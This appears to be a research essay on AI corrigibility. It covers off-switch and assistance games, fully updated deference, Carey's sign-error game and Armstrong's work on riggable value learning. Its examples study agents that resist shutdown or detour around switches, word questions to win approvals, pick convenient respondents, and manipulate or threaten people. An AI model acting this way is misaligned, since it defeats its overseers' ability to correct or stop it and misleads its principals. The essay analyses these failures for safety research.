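One way to tell the two apart is to give the principal the missing fact afterwards and see whether her answer changes. A single changed answer proves little, since half the legacy scripts that the honest agent runs are on version 2.0, and she would have refused those too. Looking at many questions together is more revealing. If the facts an agent leaves out are mostly ones that would have turned a yes into a no, it is probably trying to get a yes.

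### When the payoffs are wrong

The results about optimal play assume that both players find and follow the best pair of policies. Real people may not consider why an agent is asking. Garber and colleagues also study a principal who ignores this, and find that giving her more information can still make the agent wait less. The extra information can also lower the payoff, so an agent that shares her goals may prefer to keep her less informed. Their game lasts only one round, so she can't learn from past surprises.

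The assumption that the agent has the right goal matters more. Garber and colleagues acknowledge that a payoff function may leave out some of what a person cares about, and that an agent that avoids shutdown to maximise that payoff may then be a real concern.

Suppose that running legacy code on version 2.0 is worth −10 to the principal, because it erases something she values, but the agent still believes it is worth −1. The agent runs legacy code without asking, as before, and the true average payoff is now −0.5. If it always asked without naming the type of code, she would refuse every time and the payoff would be 0. If it always asked and named the type, the payoff would still be 2, because she would compare the facts with her values and refuse the harmful scripts.

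A full question can therefore protect her from the agent's mistakes about her values as well as from her own ignorance. An agent that is sure it knows her values won't count protection from its own mistakes as a benefit. When it has written legacy code, it estimates that asking in full would gain her only 0.5 points, when the true gain is 5, so it won't ask if the question would lose her more than 0.5 points.

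## When the agent becomes confident and stops asking

An agent that asks good questions will gradually run out of them. Benavoli and colleagues give three principles for assistance games, one of which is that the agent is "initially uncertain" about what people prefer. The agent reduces that uncertainty by doing its job.

It can be harmless for an agent to ask fewer questions as it becomes confident. A good secretary asks fewer questions in her tenth year than in her first week, but she will presumably still stop what she is doing when her employer tells her to. An agent that accepts correction only because it is uncertain may not stop once it has learned all it can, because uncertainty no longer gives it a reason to defer. Researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference.

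### The sixth option

The usual reference is Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry on a website that explains technical ideas. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a reply by Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which promotes assistance games. The argument has four steps:

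1. The agent is unsure which goal is right and believes that people know more about this than it does, so it has a reason to let them stop it.
2. If people know more, the agent can learn from them, by asking or by watching what they do.
3. Once it has learned everything it can, it no longer expects them to know better, so its reason to let them stop it is gone.
4. An agent that foresees this has a reason to avoid shutdown now, so that it can finish learning and act on the result.

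The fourth step is the most troubling, because it implies that an agent may resist while it is still unsure.

Arbital illustrates the argument in symbols, with three possible goals, and the example here uses numbers instead. An agent is developing a plot of land for its principal and thinks she is equally likely to want a school, a clinic or a park. The result is worth 100 points if it is what she wants and 0 if it isn't. If she switches the agent off, she will build the right thing herself, but less well, so the result will be worth 60 points. The agent starts on the school and sees her reach for the off switch. It concludes that she doesn't want a school, which leaves the clinic and the park at 50% each.

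| What the agent could do next | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Carry on with the school | 0 |
| Build a clinic | 50 |
| Build a park | 50 |
| Build half of each | 40 |
| Let her switch it off | 60 |
| Avoid shutdown, find out which she wants, then build it | up to 100 |

Among the first five options, the agent does best to let her switch it off, although it is a much better builder than she is. Its reason to defer gets stronger as the number of possible goals grows, and with a hundred left instead of two, a guess would be worth only 1 point. This reason for deferring fails if some compromise serves every goal well. Arbital gives the example of an agent that is unsure whether people want paperclips or staples. By making huge numbers of both, it would probably do better under the average of the two goals than people would by themselves.

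The sixth option changes the result because it beats deferring whenever the agent thinks it is more than 60% likely to identify the right building.

Designers might try to remove this option by making the agent believe that it can never find out which goal is right. Arbital argues that this would also remove the reason to defer. The agent lets the principal take over because it expects her to build a clinic or a park, whichever is right, so it can find out which is right by watching her. If she would instead build the same thing either way, such as a small clinic with a garden, watching her would teach the agent nothing. But that building would have to be a decent result under both goals, and the agent could probably build a better one itself.

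Uncertainty also does not help if it has no connection to anything people do, because the agent then has no reason to consult them about it and acts on the average of the remaining possibilities.

### Other sources of information

The original off-switch game leaves out the sixth option because the principal's decision is the agent's only source of information about the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation, since an agent with other sources may have an incentive to disable its switch and consult those instead.

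Suppose the agent with the old files could work out from the principal's email whether she needs them, with a 2% chance of error, while she answers wrongly 5% of the time. At 80% confidence, waiting for an answer with error rate ε is worth 8 − 14ε points, so her answer is worth 7.3 and the email 7.72. The agent would have deferred to anyone who was wrong less than 43% of the time if it didn't have the email, but now it prefers the email to anyone who is wrong more than 2% of the time.

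The agent wouldn't ask her after reading the email. If the email suggests she doesn't need the files, the agent becomes about 99.5% sure of it. At that level, her mistaken refusals would lose more points than her correct ones would save. So an agent can have a reason to bypass its principal while it is still quite unsure, if it expects to become sure without her.

The agent can read her email without disabling anything, as long as she lets it finish. It has an incentive to interfere with the switch because she might stop it first.

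An agent may also want to stay on because it has other plans to try. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, an essay on the assistance game (originally called CIRL), considers an off-switch game that lasts 100 rounds. In the first round, the agent proposes a plan and the principal tells it to shut down. The agent correctly infers that the plan is bad. But it has 99 rounds left and a second plan that might be good, so it disobeys the order to shut down. It drops the first plan, does nothing for the rest of the round, and proposes the second plan in the next.

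The essay fixes this by giving her a third reply, "wait". If the second plan were good, she would have said "wait" instead of "shut down", so the agent can now infer from a shutdown order that nothing it could propose is worth staying on for. The fix assumes that she knows what all the agent's other plans are worth to her. An agent that could think of a plan she had never considered might still decide that she had shut it down too soon.

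### When the agent would think a refusal was a mistake

Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, gave several replies in an exchange with Yudkowsky that Astral Codex Ten published. In one, he argued that the sixth option, staying on and observing, is itself a plan. If it might do harm, say by using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, the agent can't be sure that people would allow it, so it should ask. If it is certain to be harmless, Russell saw no problem with it.

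Theorem 1 of the off-switch paper partly supports him. The agent developing the land could propose to stay on, find out what the principal wants and build it. If she reliably approves good plans and stops bad ones, waiting for her decision is never worse than going ahead without it. So the agent can expect to gain by avoiding shutdown only if it thinks she might wrongly refuse.

The agent is sure that she wants a clinic or a park, and that it can build either one better than she can. If she still refuses, it can only suppose that she has made a mistake or hasn't understood how capable it is. She might instead want the land left as a meadow, but the agent can't consider that explanation because a meadow was never on its list of things she might want.

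Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two men disagree mainly about whether an agent could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. Russell objected that the paperclip examples give the agent absurd starting beliefs, in which the only uncertainty is what kind of paperclips people want. He thought a sensible designer would not give an agent starting beliefs that rule out the truth.

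### If the agent has learned the right values

A natural reply to the problem is that an agent that has learned what people want doesn't need correcting. If the agent knows that the principal wants a clinic, and will build her a good one, she loses nothing when it stops listening. Russell added that the agent needn't be exactly right. If its final goal gave people at least 99.9% of the true goal's value, they would probably still be far better off than if they had pursued the true goal without help.

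Yudkowsky accepted part of this. He agreed that an agent that reliably learns and pursues the right goal, which he called an "aligned Sovereign", would be a success. But it would not be corrigible. If the programmers had left out one line of the learning rule, the agent would not let them add it later, because the change would make things worse by the agent's own standards. According to Arbital, the agent also has as much reason to protect the starting beliefs from which it learns its goal as it would have to protect a fixed goal.

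Russell's 99.9% described how much value people would end up with. An agent whose goal is 99.9% correct can still produce a much worse outcome than that, if the missing part matters and the agent is powerful enough to sacrifice it for small gains elsewhere. Yudkowsky expected that an agent using any currently known learning rule would learn a goal so far from what people value that pursuing it would destroy everything they care about. Neither had evidence from an actual system of the kind they were discussing.

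The other half of the reply is that the agent will never finish learning, because people's preferences are complicated and new situations raise new questions. An agent that knows exactly which files its principal needs this year will be unsure again when she changes jobs. Russell described an agent that starts with weak beliefs and converges slowly, acting cautiously and asking permission as it goes. This seems right for most ordinary assistants, and the fully updated agent may be a long way off.

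Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops exploring when it no longer expects to find evidence worth the trouble, even if it is still uncertain. For example, it stops asking questions when they take up too much of its principal's time. Lasting uncertainty therefore protects people only when they could still tell the agent something useful and the agent recognises this.

### A learning rule that is right in the limit

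Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, has a different answer. Many researchers value corrigibility because it might save them from needing to teach an AI system human values correctly, since people could stop a system that got them wrong and try again. Christiano argues that uncertainty about the goal doesn't remove that need. After enough evidence, the agent will act on whatever its learning procedure has concluded, so designers still need a procedure that gives the right answer in the limit.

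In Arbital's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano explains why it is hard to infer what a person wants. He supposes we have a complete table of what the person would do in every possible situation, and a computer with unlimited speed and memory. The task is to use the table to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy version because it removes every practical difficulty, and he thinks it remains wide open.

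Behaviour reflects both what people want and the mistakes they make in pursuing it, and the table doesn't separate the two. Suppose a principal has kept a folder for ten years without opening it. She may want to keep it, or she may want it gone and never get round to deleting it. Both explanations can fit everything she has ever done and would ever do. Even asking her doesn't settle the matter, since she might deceive herself about why she keeps it.

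Both models predict her behaviour equally well, so designers can't choose between them by testing which predicts better, as they can in most of machine learning. An agent that predicted her behaviour perfectly could imitate her, mistakes included. To do better than she does, it needs to know which parts of her behaviour are mistakes. Researchers usually assume that people choose well apart from random noise. Christiano thinks this assumption can be good enough in a narrow domain such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for running a company or designing a city.

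This affects both sides of the argument about fully updated deference. If the agent's assumptions about mistakes favour one explanation of the folder, more evidence about her behaviour will never change its mind. If those assumptions favour neither explanation, the agent will stay unsure, but it won't expect her to be able to help, so it will act on the average of the two.

Russell objected to the idea that learning values merely moves the difficulty from the goal to the learning rule. He compared it to saying that someone who writes a correct procedure for finding square roots has merely moved the difficulty of finding a particular root, which nobody believes. Yudkowsky agreed that looking for a rule for learning human values is progress, because the rule is almost certainly much simpler than the values themselves. They disagreed about whether anyone was close to finding one, and about what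 would happen if someone used a rule that was slightly wrong.

### An error of sign

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) presents a small game to show what happens when the error is in a part of the agent's model that it never questions. The agent chooses between a safe action, which is always worth 1 to the person, and a risky one, which is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on her preferences. She knows her preferences, but the agent doesn't. She tells the agent which action to take, and it makes the final choice.

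A correctly programmed agent treats her order as evidence. There is a 10% chance, however, that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the agent adds 52 where it should subtract it:

| | Risky action, harmless case | Risky action, harmful case | Safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 2 | −50 | 1 |
| Faulty agent's figure | 2 | 54 | 1 |

The faulty agent calculates that the risky action is better in both cases, so it takes that action whatever she says. The error does damage only in the harmful case, or 10% × 50% = 5% of the time. Those cases add 0.05 × −50 = −2.5 to the average. Even if every other case earned the maximum of 2 points, the average would be −0.6, so no strategy of hers can make the game worth playing.

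Carey then lets her order a shutdown after the agent has started on the risky course. This makes no difference, because shutting down is worth 0 and the faulty agent expects at least 2 from carrying on.

If the designers hard-code the agent to obey a shutdown order, she can protect herself. She orders the safe action, and if the agent starts the risky one anyway, she orders it to stop. A correct agent earns her 1 point and a faulty one earns her 0, so she averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. This works because the stop doesn't depend on the agent's opinion of her order.

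It stops working when the agent can reach its goal by a route where she can't stop it. The faulty agent takes that route because people occasionally give wrong orders, and staying away from the switch is the only sure way to avoid a mistaken shutdown. The average result is negative again.

Carey tries two repairs. The first gives the agent a large reward for shutting down. The faulty agent then obeys, but the correct one shuts down too, so the person gets nothing from either. The second gives the agent exactly the reward it would have expected from carrying on, so it has no preference. Whether the switch works then depends on a trivial detail of the detour around it. If the detour involves a small loss, the agent leaves the switch alone and the person can get her 0.9 points. If it brings a small gain, for example because the agent can reuse the switch's parts, the agent takes the detour and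 she loses.

### How corrections come to look like mistakes

The faulty agent ignores the person even though it is trying to do what is best for her and updates its beliefs correctly on everything she says. Carey's agents assume that she nearly always gives the best order and otherwise picks one at random, so they expect her to be wrong at most about 0.5% of the time. According to the faulty agent's figures, the risky action is always best for her, so the agent concludes that an order to take the safe one must be a mistake.

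She is as likely to slip in the harmful case as in the harmless one, so by Bayes's rule her order does not change the agent's belief about which case it is in. Even if she repeated the order a hundred times, the agent would conclude that she had slipped each time.

Researchers call this misspecification, an error in the agent's built-in model of the principal's values or behaviour that evidence cannot correct. Carey notes that the earlier theorems don't apply to the faulty agent, because they assume its beliefs are correct given what it has observed.

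The faulty agent would have obeyed if it had given even a 1% chance to the true figures, and so a 0.5% chance to the risky action being worth −50. If the risky action were worth −50, the human would almost certainly order the safe one. If it were not, she would order the safe one only by mistake, about 0.5% of the time. A single order to take the safe action therefore raises the agent's probability that the risky action is worth −50 from 0.5% to 50%. The expected value of the risky action falls to about −11, so the agent obeys.

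This supports Russell's view that designers mustn't rule out the truth. But designers would have to think of making the agent doubt the sign, and everything else that might be wrong. Carey argues that an agent would need to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that exact reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable. Designers will have to use approximations, which may contain errors of their own. Neth describes the general dilemma: researchers can prove that an agent will defer if they make strong assumptions, but these may not hold for real agents, and weaker assumptions that hold more widely let them prove little.

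An agent could also notice that its model was predicting badly. If slips happen 0.5% of the time, the chance of four in a row is about 1 in 1.6 billion. A sensible person would suspect she had overlooked some possibility before she believed in such a coincidence. Bayesian updating only compares the listed possibilities with one another, so the agent needs a separate test of whether any of them fits.

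Milli and colleagues proposed such a test, in which the agent obeys its first few orders and checks whether its model can explain them. Carey shows how an agent with a different error can pass it. Suppose the agent's software treats two actions as one, and whenever the agent chooses that action for itself, it performs the worse version. During the trial period, the person keeps ordering the better version. The agent sees her order the action it predicted each time, so it passes the test. From then on, it performs the worse version. If the better version was shutting down, the agent could ignore every later order to stop.

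An agent with a richer theory of human error can explain away more of what people tell it. Suppose its designers built in the assumption that people refuse to delete things out of sentiment. When the principal refuses to delete some files, the agent attributes her refusal to sentiment. When she explains that she needs the files for a tax audit, it decides that she is making excuses. A reader commented on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* that irrational principals cause fairly little trouble if the agent knows exactly how they are irrational and hasn't ruled out their real values, but cause more if its account of their irrationality is wrong. The agent may then discount the statements that could have corrected it.

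### Keeping the agent unsure

Designers could try to keep the agent asking questions by making it less confident than its evidence warrants, but simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that this makes the agent less useful.

The loss arises because the agent has to decide what to propose before anyone can approve it. In the simulations, the designer knew what customers wanted on average, and the agent also received a noisy signal of what its own customer wanted. The designer could keep the agent unsure by telling it that the signal was noisier than it was.

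Suppose 60% of customers want old files archived and 40% want them deleted, and one customer's behaviour is four times as likely if she wants deletion as if she wants archiving. An agent that uses this evidence properly is 73% sure that she wants deletion, and proposes it. If the designer has told the agent that the behaviour is only 1.2 times as likely, it puts the probability of deletion at 44% and proposes archiving. It is less sure and so has more reason to wait for her answer, but she will probably refuse its plan. If an approved plan scores 10 points and a refused one scores 0, the agent's average score falls from 7.3 to 2.7. An agent with more plans to choose from has more ways to pick the wrong one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should represent the agent's uncertainty accurately, since an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one is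 ineffective.

The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a rule for handing over decisions when an agent's confidence is low works only as well as that confidence tracks how often the agent is right. Lowering the agent's confidence across the board would make it hand over more decisions, but not necessarily the ones it would have got wrong.

Artificial doubt may not last, either. Suppose designers make the agent start at 50% confidence that the principal doesn't need her files, when the evidence supports 80%. The agent then finds two independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if she doesn't need the files as if she does. These raise its confidence to 80%, so the designers have delayed that level of confidence by two observations. To keep the agent unsure permanently, they would have to stop it learning from evidence. But her answers are evidence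 too, so the agent would have no reason to ask her anything unless the designers made an exception for her answers.

Designers would like an agent that keeps learning but continues to suspect its own conclusions. Arbital describes an agent which believes that, if people try to shut it down, its final view of the goal will be worse than theirs, even after it has taken their reaction into account. The difficulty is explaining why the agent wouldn't revise its view until it no longer expected to be wrong. Arbital compares this with a puzzle called Death in Damascus, in which Death, an excellent predictor, has told a man that he will die in whichever of two cities he chooses. Some decision theories can represent the man's situation, but nobody has turned them into a design for a corrigible agent.

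Other researchers have left the question open. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) mentions that an agent's uncertainty about goals might stay stable while it learns, but relies on a different method. Benavoli and colleagues ask whether knowing what people value could help designers choose starting beliefs that favour deferring. What the agent learns later could still overturn those beliefs.

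More uncertainty would also not have helped Carey's faulty agent. It correctly gave the harmful and harmless cases equal probability, so it was already as unsure as it could be about which one it faced. But it was certain of the figures themselves, because its designers hadn't thought to make it doubt them. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for people to verify, that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. The agent must also have no incentive to remove the module. Several later designs likewise try to secure deference without relying on the agent's doubts about what people want, including those in *The Oversight Game* (2025) and Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025).

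## How an agent can profit by choosing whom and how to ask

An agent that asks a clarifying question also decides how to word it, when to ask it and whom to ask. A careless choice can waste the principal's time or leave out a fact she needed. If the agent would gain from a particular answer, it has a reason to choose the question most likely to produce it.

### A question worded to get a yes

The agent with the old files could ask, "Should I delete these, or do you still need some of them?" It could also ask, "Shall I clear out all this old junk for you?" Suppose there are 100 batches of files and the principal needs something in 20 of them. She answers the neutral question correctly every time. When asked the leading question, she approves the 80 harmless deletions but also 15 of the 20 that will harm her.

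| | Neutral question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| She approves a safe deletion | 80 | 80 |
| She approves a harmful deletion | 0 | 15 |
| She refuses | 20 | 5 |
| Average score if every yes earns 10 points | 8 | 9.5 |
| Average value to her | 8 | 3.5 |

An agent that scores 10 points for a yes and 0 for a no prefers the leading question, which earns it 9.5 points on average, compared with 8 for the neutral question. Each of the 15 extra approvals from the leading question earns this agent 10 points but loses her 30. An agent that wants what is good for her, and knows how the wording affects her, therefore prefers the neutral question, which is worth 8 points to her on average, compared with 3.5 for the leading one.

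The leading question still has a little value to the second agent. It catches 5 harmful deletions, so it is better than deleting without asking, which is worth 2 points. If she said yes every time, the question would be worth exactly 2 points too, and the agent would be in the same position as the alarm salesman.

An agent may care about both her good and getting a yes. It faces the same trade-off as the partly aligned agent that also wanted free disk space, so it would ask honestly about large harms but have a reason to slant its questions about small ones.

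An agent can influence the answer by choosing when to ask, even if the question is worded neutrally. If a person approves anything put to her at the end of a long day, the agent can get extra approvals by waiting until six o'clock to ask.

### Cake or death

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, believed he was the first to treat this problem formally. He considered agents that learn their values while they work, and so already have some values when they decide what to ask. A capable agent could predict the answers to possible questions and choose which to ask accordingly. Besides asking leading questions, it could pick the respondent, pick a moment when the respondent is tired or alert, use ambiguous terms, or pose hypothetical cases that draw out a convenient reply. In extreme cases, the agent might bribe or threaten someone, or take over the communication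 channel and send itself the answers. *Proper value learning through indifference* adds that an agent could choose the order in which it processes the evidence, which would be very hard to detect.

Armstrong's main example is named after a comedy sketch by Eddie Izzard. An agent thinks it is equally likely that it should bake cakes and that it should cause deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death counts for 1 point if it is the right thing to produce. The agent can ask which is right before it acts.

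The agent should ask. If the answer is "cake" it will score 1, and if the answer is "death" it will score 3, for an average of 2. Without asking, it would cause three deaths and expect 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. But a designer can easily write an agent that judges its future actions by its present values, which are split evenly between cake and death. That agent values one cake at 0.5 and three deaths at 1.5 whatever the answer is, so it expects an average of only 1 from asking and doesn't ask.

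Designers can correct this mistake by making the agent judge each outcome by the values it will have at that point, but a subtler problem remains. Suppose the agent has already worked out that the answer will be "cake". Asking is then worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay evenly split between cake and death, and three deaths are still worth 1.5. So it avoids asking even though it knows the answer. Armstrong compares this to plausible deniability. If cakes were the easier option, the agent would instead sacrifice something to ask and have "cake" confirmed.

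This agent expects to change its mind in a known direction but has not changed it yet. A Bayesian never does this, because her current probability already equals the average of the probabilities she would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is. Armstrong proposes the same condition for values and calls it "conservation of expected ethics".

In the file example, the agent starts out 80% sure that deletion is safe. If it took every yes to the leading question at face value, it would expect to end up convinced 95% of the time, which the condition rules out. If it allows for the wording, a yes raises its probability that deletion is safe to 80/95, or about 84%, and a no lowers it to 0%. Its expected confidence after asking is then 0.95 × 80/95 + 0.05 × 0, which is still 80%, so it can't expect to become more confident by changing how it asks.

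Armstrong found that the condition wasn't sufficient. Suppose the agent will learn before acting whether it can produce three cakes or three deaths, and expects to be told that the right goal is whichever is harder. Because that answer favours neither cakes nor deaths, hearing it wouldn't change the average probabilities, but it would reduce the agent's expected score from 1.5 to 1, so the agent avoids hearing it. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any further fact. He acknowledged that nobody knew how to build an agent that satisfied this requirement, and that it might be too strict to be useful.

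### The child and the two parents

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory from these puzzles. Its running example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. Either parent will give a definite answer, and the child adopts the first answer it hears as its goal. Becoming a banker is easier, so it is worth 10 points to a child who has that goal, while becoming a doctor is worth 1 point to a child who has that goal.

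The child's rule is the same throughout, but its beliefs about the parents determine whether it can exploit that rule:

| What the child believes beforehand | Kind of learning process |
|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The parents agree, and are equally likely to favour either career | Uninfluenceable |

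With the first set of beliefs, the child chooses its career by choosing which parent to ask, but with the last set, the answer is already settled and the child will learn it from either parent.

The formal definitions treat a learning process as any rule that assigns probabilities to goals after a history h, which is the full record of what the agent did and observed. Let e(h) be the average of the possible goals, weighted by those probabilities. The process is unriggable if

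Σ<sub>h</sub> P(h | π) e(h)

is the same for every policy π that the agent could follow, and riggable otherwise. (The condition must also hold when the agent is partway through.) The process is uninfluenceable if

P(R | h) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

where R is a goal and μ is one way the world outside the agent might be. The goal depends only on μ, and the agent's history matters only as evidence about μ.

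An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable, but the child with independent parents shows that an unriggable process can still be influenceable. Whichever parent the child asks, it has a 50% chance of ending up as a banker, so its choice can't shift the average. But in a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child would become certain of whichever answer it heard. No single fact about the right career could match both answers, so in that world the child's choice of parent determines which career it concludes is right.

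An agent can exploit that gap even though it can't shift the average. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can change the rule so that it earns the point if its opponent wins. Each colour is still equally likely to be the one it wants to win, but the agent will make the change because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

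The paper proves a partial converse, that every unriggable process has the same average goals as some uninfluenceable one, provided the list of possible worlds is long enough. But an agent can have an uninfluenceable process in this sense without learning anything that a person would recognise as the answer to the question. For the independent parents, the equivalent "fact" in a world where both say "banker" is one and a half times the banker's goal minus half the doctor's. In a world where they disagree, it is half of each.

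More careful inquiry can also make a process easier to exploit. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a plain-language companion to the paper, describes an agent that wants to know whether people prefer cake or death and meets two guards, one truthful and one a liar. If the agent immediately asks one at random and adopts the answer, it may well adopt the wrong goal, but it learns from a fact it didn't control. It could instead investigate which guard is truthful and adopt that guard's answer only once it is sure. But if it comes to expect an answer it doesn't want, it can stop investigating just short of certainty, or use the time to get control of the truthful guard.

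Picking the respondent at random is not always enough either. *Cake or death toy model for corrigibility* describes a world in which 100 people would say "cake" and one would say "death", and the agent is about to create 1,000 more people and can choose which answer they would give. By making them all favour death, it could raise the chance that a randomly chosen person says "death" from about 1% to 91%.

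### The experiments in a small grid

Armstrong and colleagues also trained simulated agents on the career question. Each agent moved around a grid of twelve squares, starting one step from a father and two steps from a mother. The grid also held money and a stethoscope. The agent lost 0.1 points with every step. The money was worth 10 points to an agent whose goal was banking, and the stethoscope was worth 1 point to an agent whose goal was medicine. An agent that had asked neither parent gave each goal a weight of one half.

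The researchers stipulated that the mother's answer was correct. They compared the ordinary agent, which adopted the first answer it heard, with a "counterfactual" agent, whose goal was whatever the mother would say if asked.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent learned to do | Its score by its own goal | Its true score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
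| Both "doctor" | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer, independently | Ask the father and follow his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, either one | Ask the father and follow his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent already knew what the mother would say. But under its rule, banking became the goal only after she had said so. The agent therefore took five steps to visit her and come back for the money, when one step would have been enough. A log of its behaviour would show an agent that asked a question and did as it was told, even though the question was pointless and the agent had picked the parent who would give the profitable reply.

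When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoided them. As long as it hadn't asked, it could count the money at half its value, for a score of 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 points. But under the goal it knew it would have adopted after asking, the money was worth nothing and the agent lost 0.1 points for the step.

With independent parents, the agent's failure was less sinister. It had no preference between the parents' likely answers and asked the father because he was closer, which saved two steps, or 0.2 points. But the parents disagreed half the time, and when they did, the agent pursued the wrong career and its true score was −0.3. Its true average was therefore (5.2 − 0.3)/2 = 2.45, about half of what the counterfactual agent earned. An assistant that asks whichever colleague replies fastest could make the same mistake, even if it has no preference about the answer.

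The researchers built these tiny worlds to bring out the problems. The results show that an ordinary trial-and-error method finds the strategies that the theory predicts, but not how often a language model would find those strategies.

### Paying for the convenient answer

The pointless question wasted 0.4 points, and an agent may be willing to waste much more. Suppose again that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", but this time asking the mother carries a 1-point penalty whatever the goal.

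| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Value by the banker's goal | 9 | 10 |
| Value by the doctor's goal | 0 | 1 |

Under either goal, the child scores higher by asking the father. But it will be a banker if it asks the mother and a doctor if it asks the father, so it compares 9 points for asking the mother with 1 for asking the father, and asks the mother. It would do so for any penalty below 9 points for asking her.

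The paper calls this sacrificing reward with certainty, meaning that another policy was sure to do better on every goal the agent might have ended up with. An agent that acts optimally in an unriggable process never does this. By Theorem 7, a process is riggable exactly when its goals can be relabelled so that the agent's best policy sacrifices reward with certainty. Relabelling keeps the rule the same but attaches different goals to the answers, in a way that preserves averages.

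The proof builds a table like the one above from any riggable process. In such a process, two courses of action must lead to different average goals. The proof uses goals that all score the second course 1 point higher than the first, but sets their scores so that the average goal resulting from the first course gives higher scores overall. The agent then takes the first course to get the goal that gives higher scores, although every goal on the list rates the second course better.

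A designer therefore can't conclude much from an agent's good behaviour with one set of goals. If both careers had been equally easy, the child would have had no reason to favour its mother, but its learning process would have been just as riggable. The problem would have appeared as soon as one career became easier.

### Would an agent in an assistance game do this?

Laidlaw and colleagues state that assistance games remove incentives for deception, since the reward depends on the principal's real goal whatever she says. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives conditions under which a version of this is true. The agent's only reason to influence a person's answers is to make them more informative about her goal if:

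- her answer affects the world only through what the agent does next;
- her answer tells the agent about nothing except her goal;
- the agent's reward doesn't depend on the answer itself.

The agent that scores 10 points for a yes violates the last condition. An agent could violate the first if each approval went on its record and earned it wider permissions, because it would then benefit even from approvals that gave it no information.

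Even a well-designed agent has an interest in the principal's answers, but its interest is in their accuracy rather than in getting a particular answer. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a system that recommends how much a person should eat, based on her step counter. The system would gain from a more accurate counter, because it could give better advice, but it would gain nothing by making the counter read high. It would also gain if she exercised more, because exercise improves the fitness it is trying to maximise. An agent in an assistance game should treat the principal's answers like the step counter, while an agent that scores points for approval treats them like the exercise.

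Armstrong (2016), in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, argued that an agent in an assistance game might still force a person to confirm whichever goal was easiest to satisfy. Christiano replied that he couldn't construct a Bayesian agent that would do this, even one with a badly wrong model of people. An agent that understands that its own pressure produced the answer won't take the answer as evidence, and an agent that doesn't understand this won't expect the pressure to help. Christiano saw only two exceptions. The designers might tell the agent directly how to update on what people say, instead of giving it a model of why they say it, or they might write a model in which the agent's actions help determine what people want.

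His argument holds for the agent with the files, but it protects her less than it might seem to. Suppose the agent wants what is good for her and wrongly thinks both wordings are equally reliable. It expects 8 points from either, so it has no motive to mislead her, but it also has no reason to avoid the leading question and will choose it if it is a few words shorter. On average she then gets 3.5 points, the same as if the agent had tricked her.

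Armstrong answered that most proposed methods for learning values fall under the exceptions, probably including those based on approval. He also gave an example of how badly an agent might misread an answer it had influenced. If an agent assumes that people are perfectly rational, and someone at gunpoint reports being perfectly happy, it has to conclude that she enjoys being threatened. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* raises a similar worry about assistance games, since a model of how people answer when pursuing their goals may not describe answers the agent has tampered with.

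Both men seem to be right about the systems they had in mind. An agent trying to discover a fixed hidden goal has no use for a false yes. But under many practical rules, the agent needs the answer itself, whether or not it is true. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that earns reward for admitting people to a private forum if they have a right to enter. The bot checks this by asking for a password, and it can earn more by revealing the password as it asks. (Wireheading is the usual term for an agent taking control of its own reward signal.) A programming agent that earns reward for finished tasks, but must get a yes before deleting anything, is in much the same position. The reward for finishing makes it prefer the wording that gets a yes 95% of the time.

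### Asking what the answer would have been

Armstrong and colleagues propose a remedy that can make any learning process uninfluenceable. They explain it with three instructions that people might give to a new agent about a goal written on paper in an envelope:

1. Pursue the goal that somebody wrote an hour ago. The agent can't change what is in the envelope, so the process is uninfluenceable.
2. Pursue the goal that will be in the envelope an hour from now. The agent can write its own, so the process is highly riggable.
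3. Pursue the goal that somebody would have written an hour from now if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but that tells it nothing about what the message would otherwise have been.

The general method is to choose a default policy π and define the agent's goal as the one it would have learned by following π:

P(R | μ) = Σ<sub>h</sub> P(h | π, μ) P(R | h)

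The right-hand side depends on the world μ and the default policy, but not on what the agent does. In the grid, the default was to walk straight to the mother, so the counterfactual agent could go directly to the money when it knew what she would say.

In the files example, the default could be to ask the neutral question on an ordinary morning, and the agent would aim to do whatever she would have said in reply. The agent could still ask the leading question, but a yes would be only 84% reliable as a sign of that answer, so it would value the leading question at 3.5 points and the neutral one at 8. This remedy gives an agent with no independent idea of what is good for her the same reason to ask honestly as an agent that has one.

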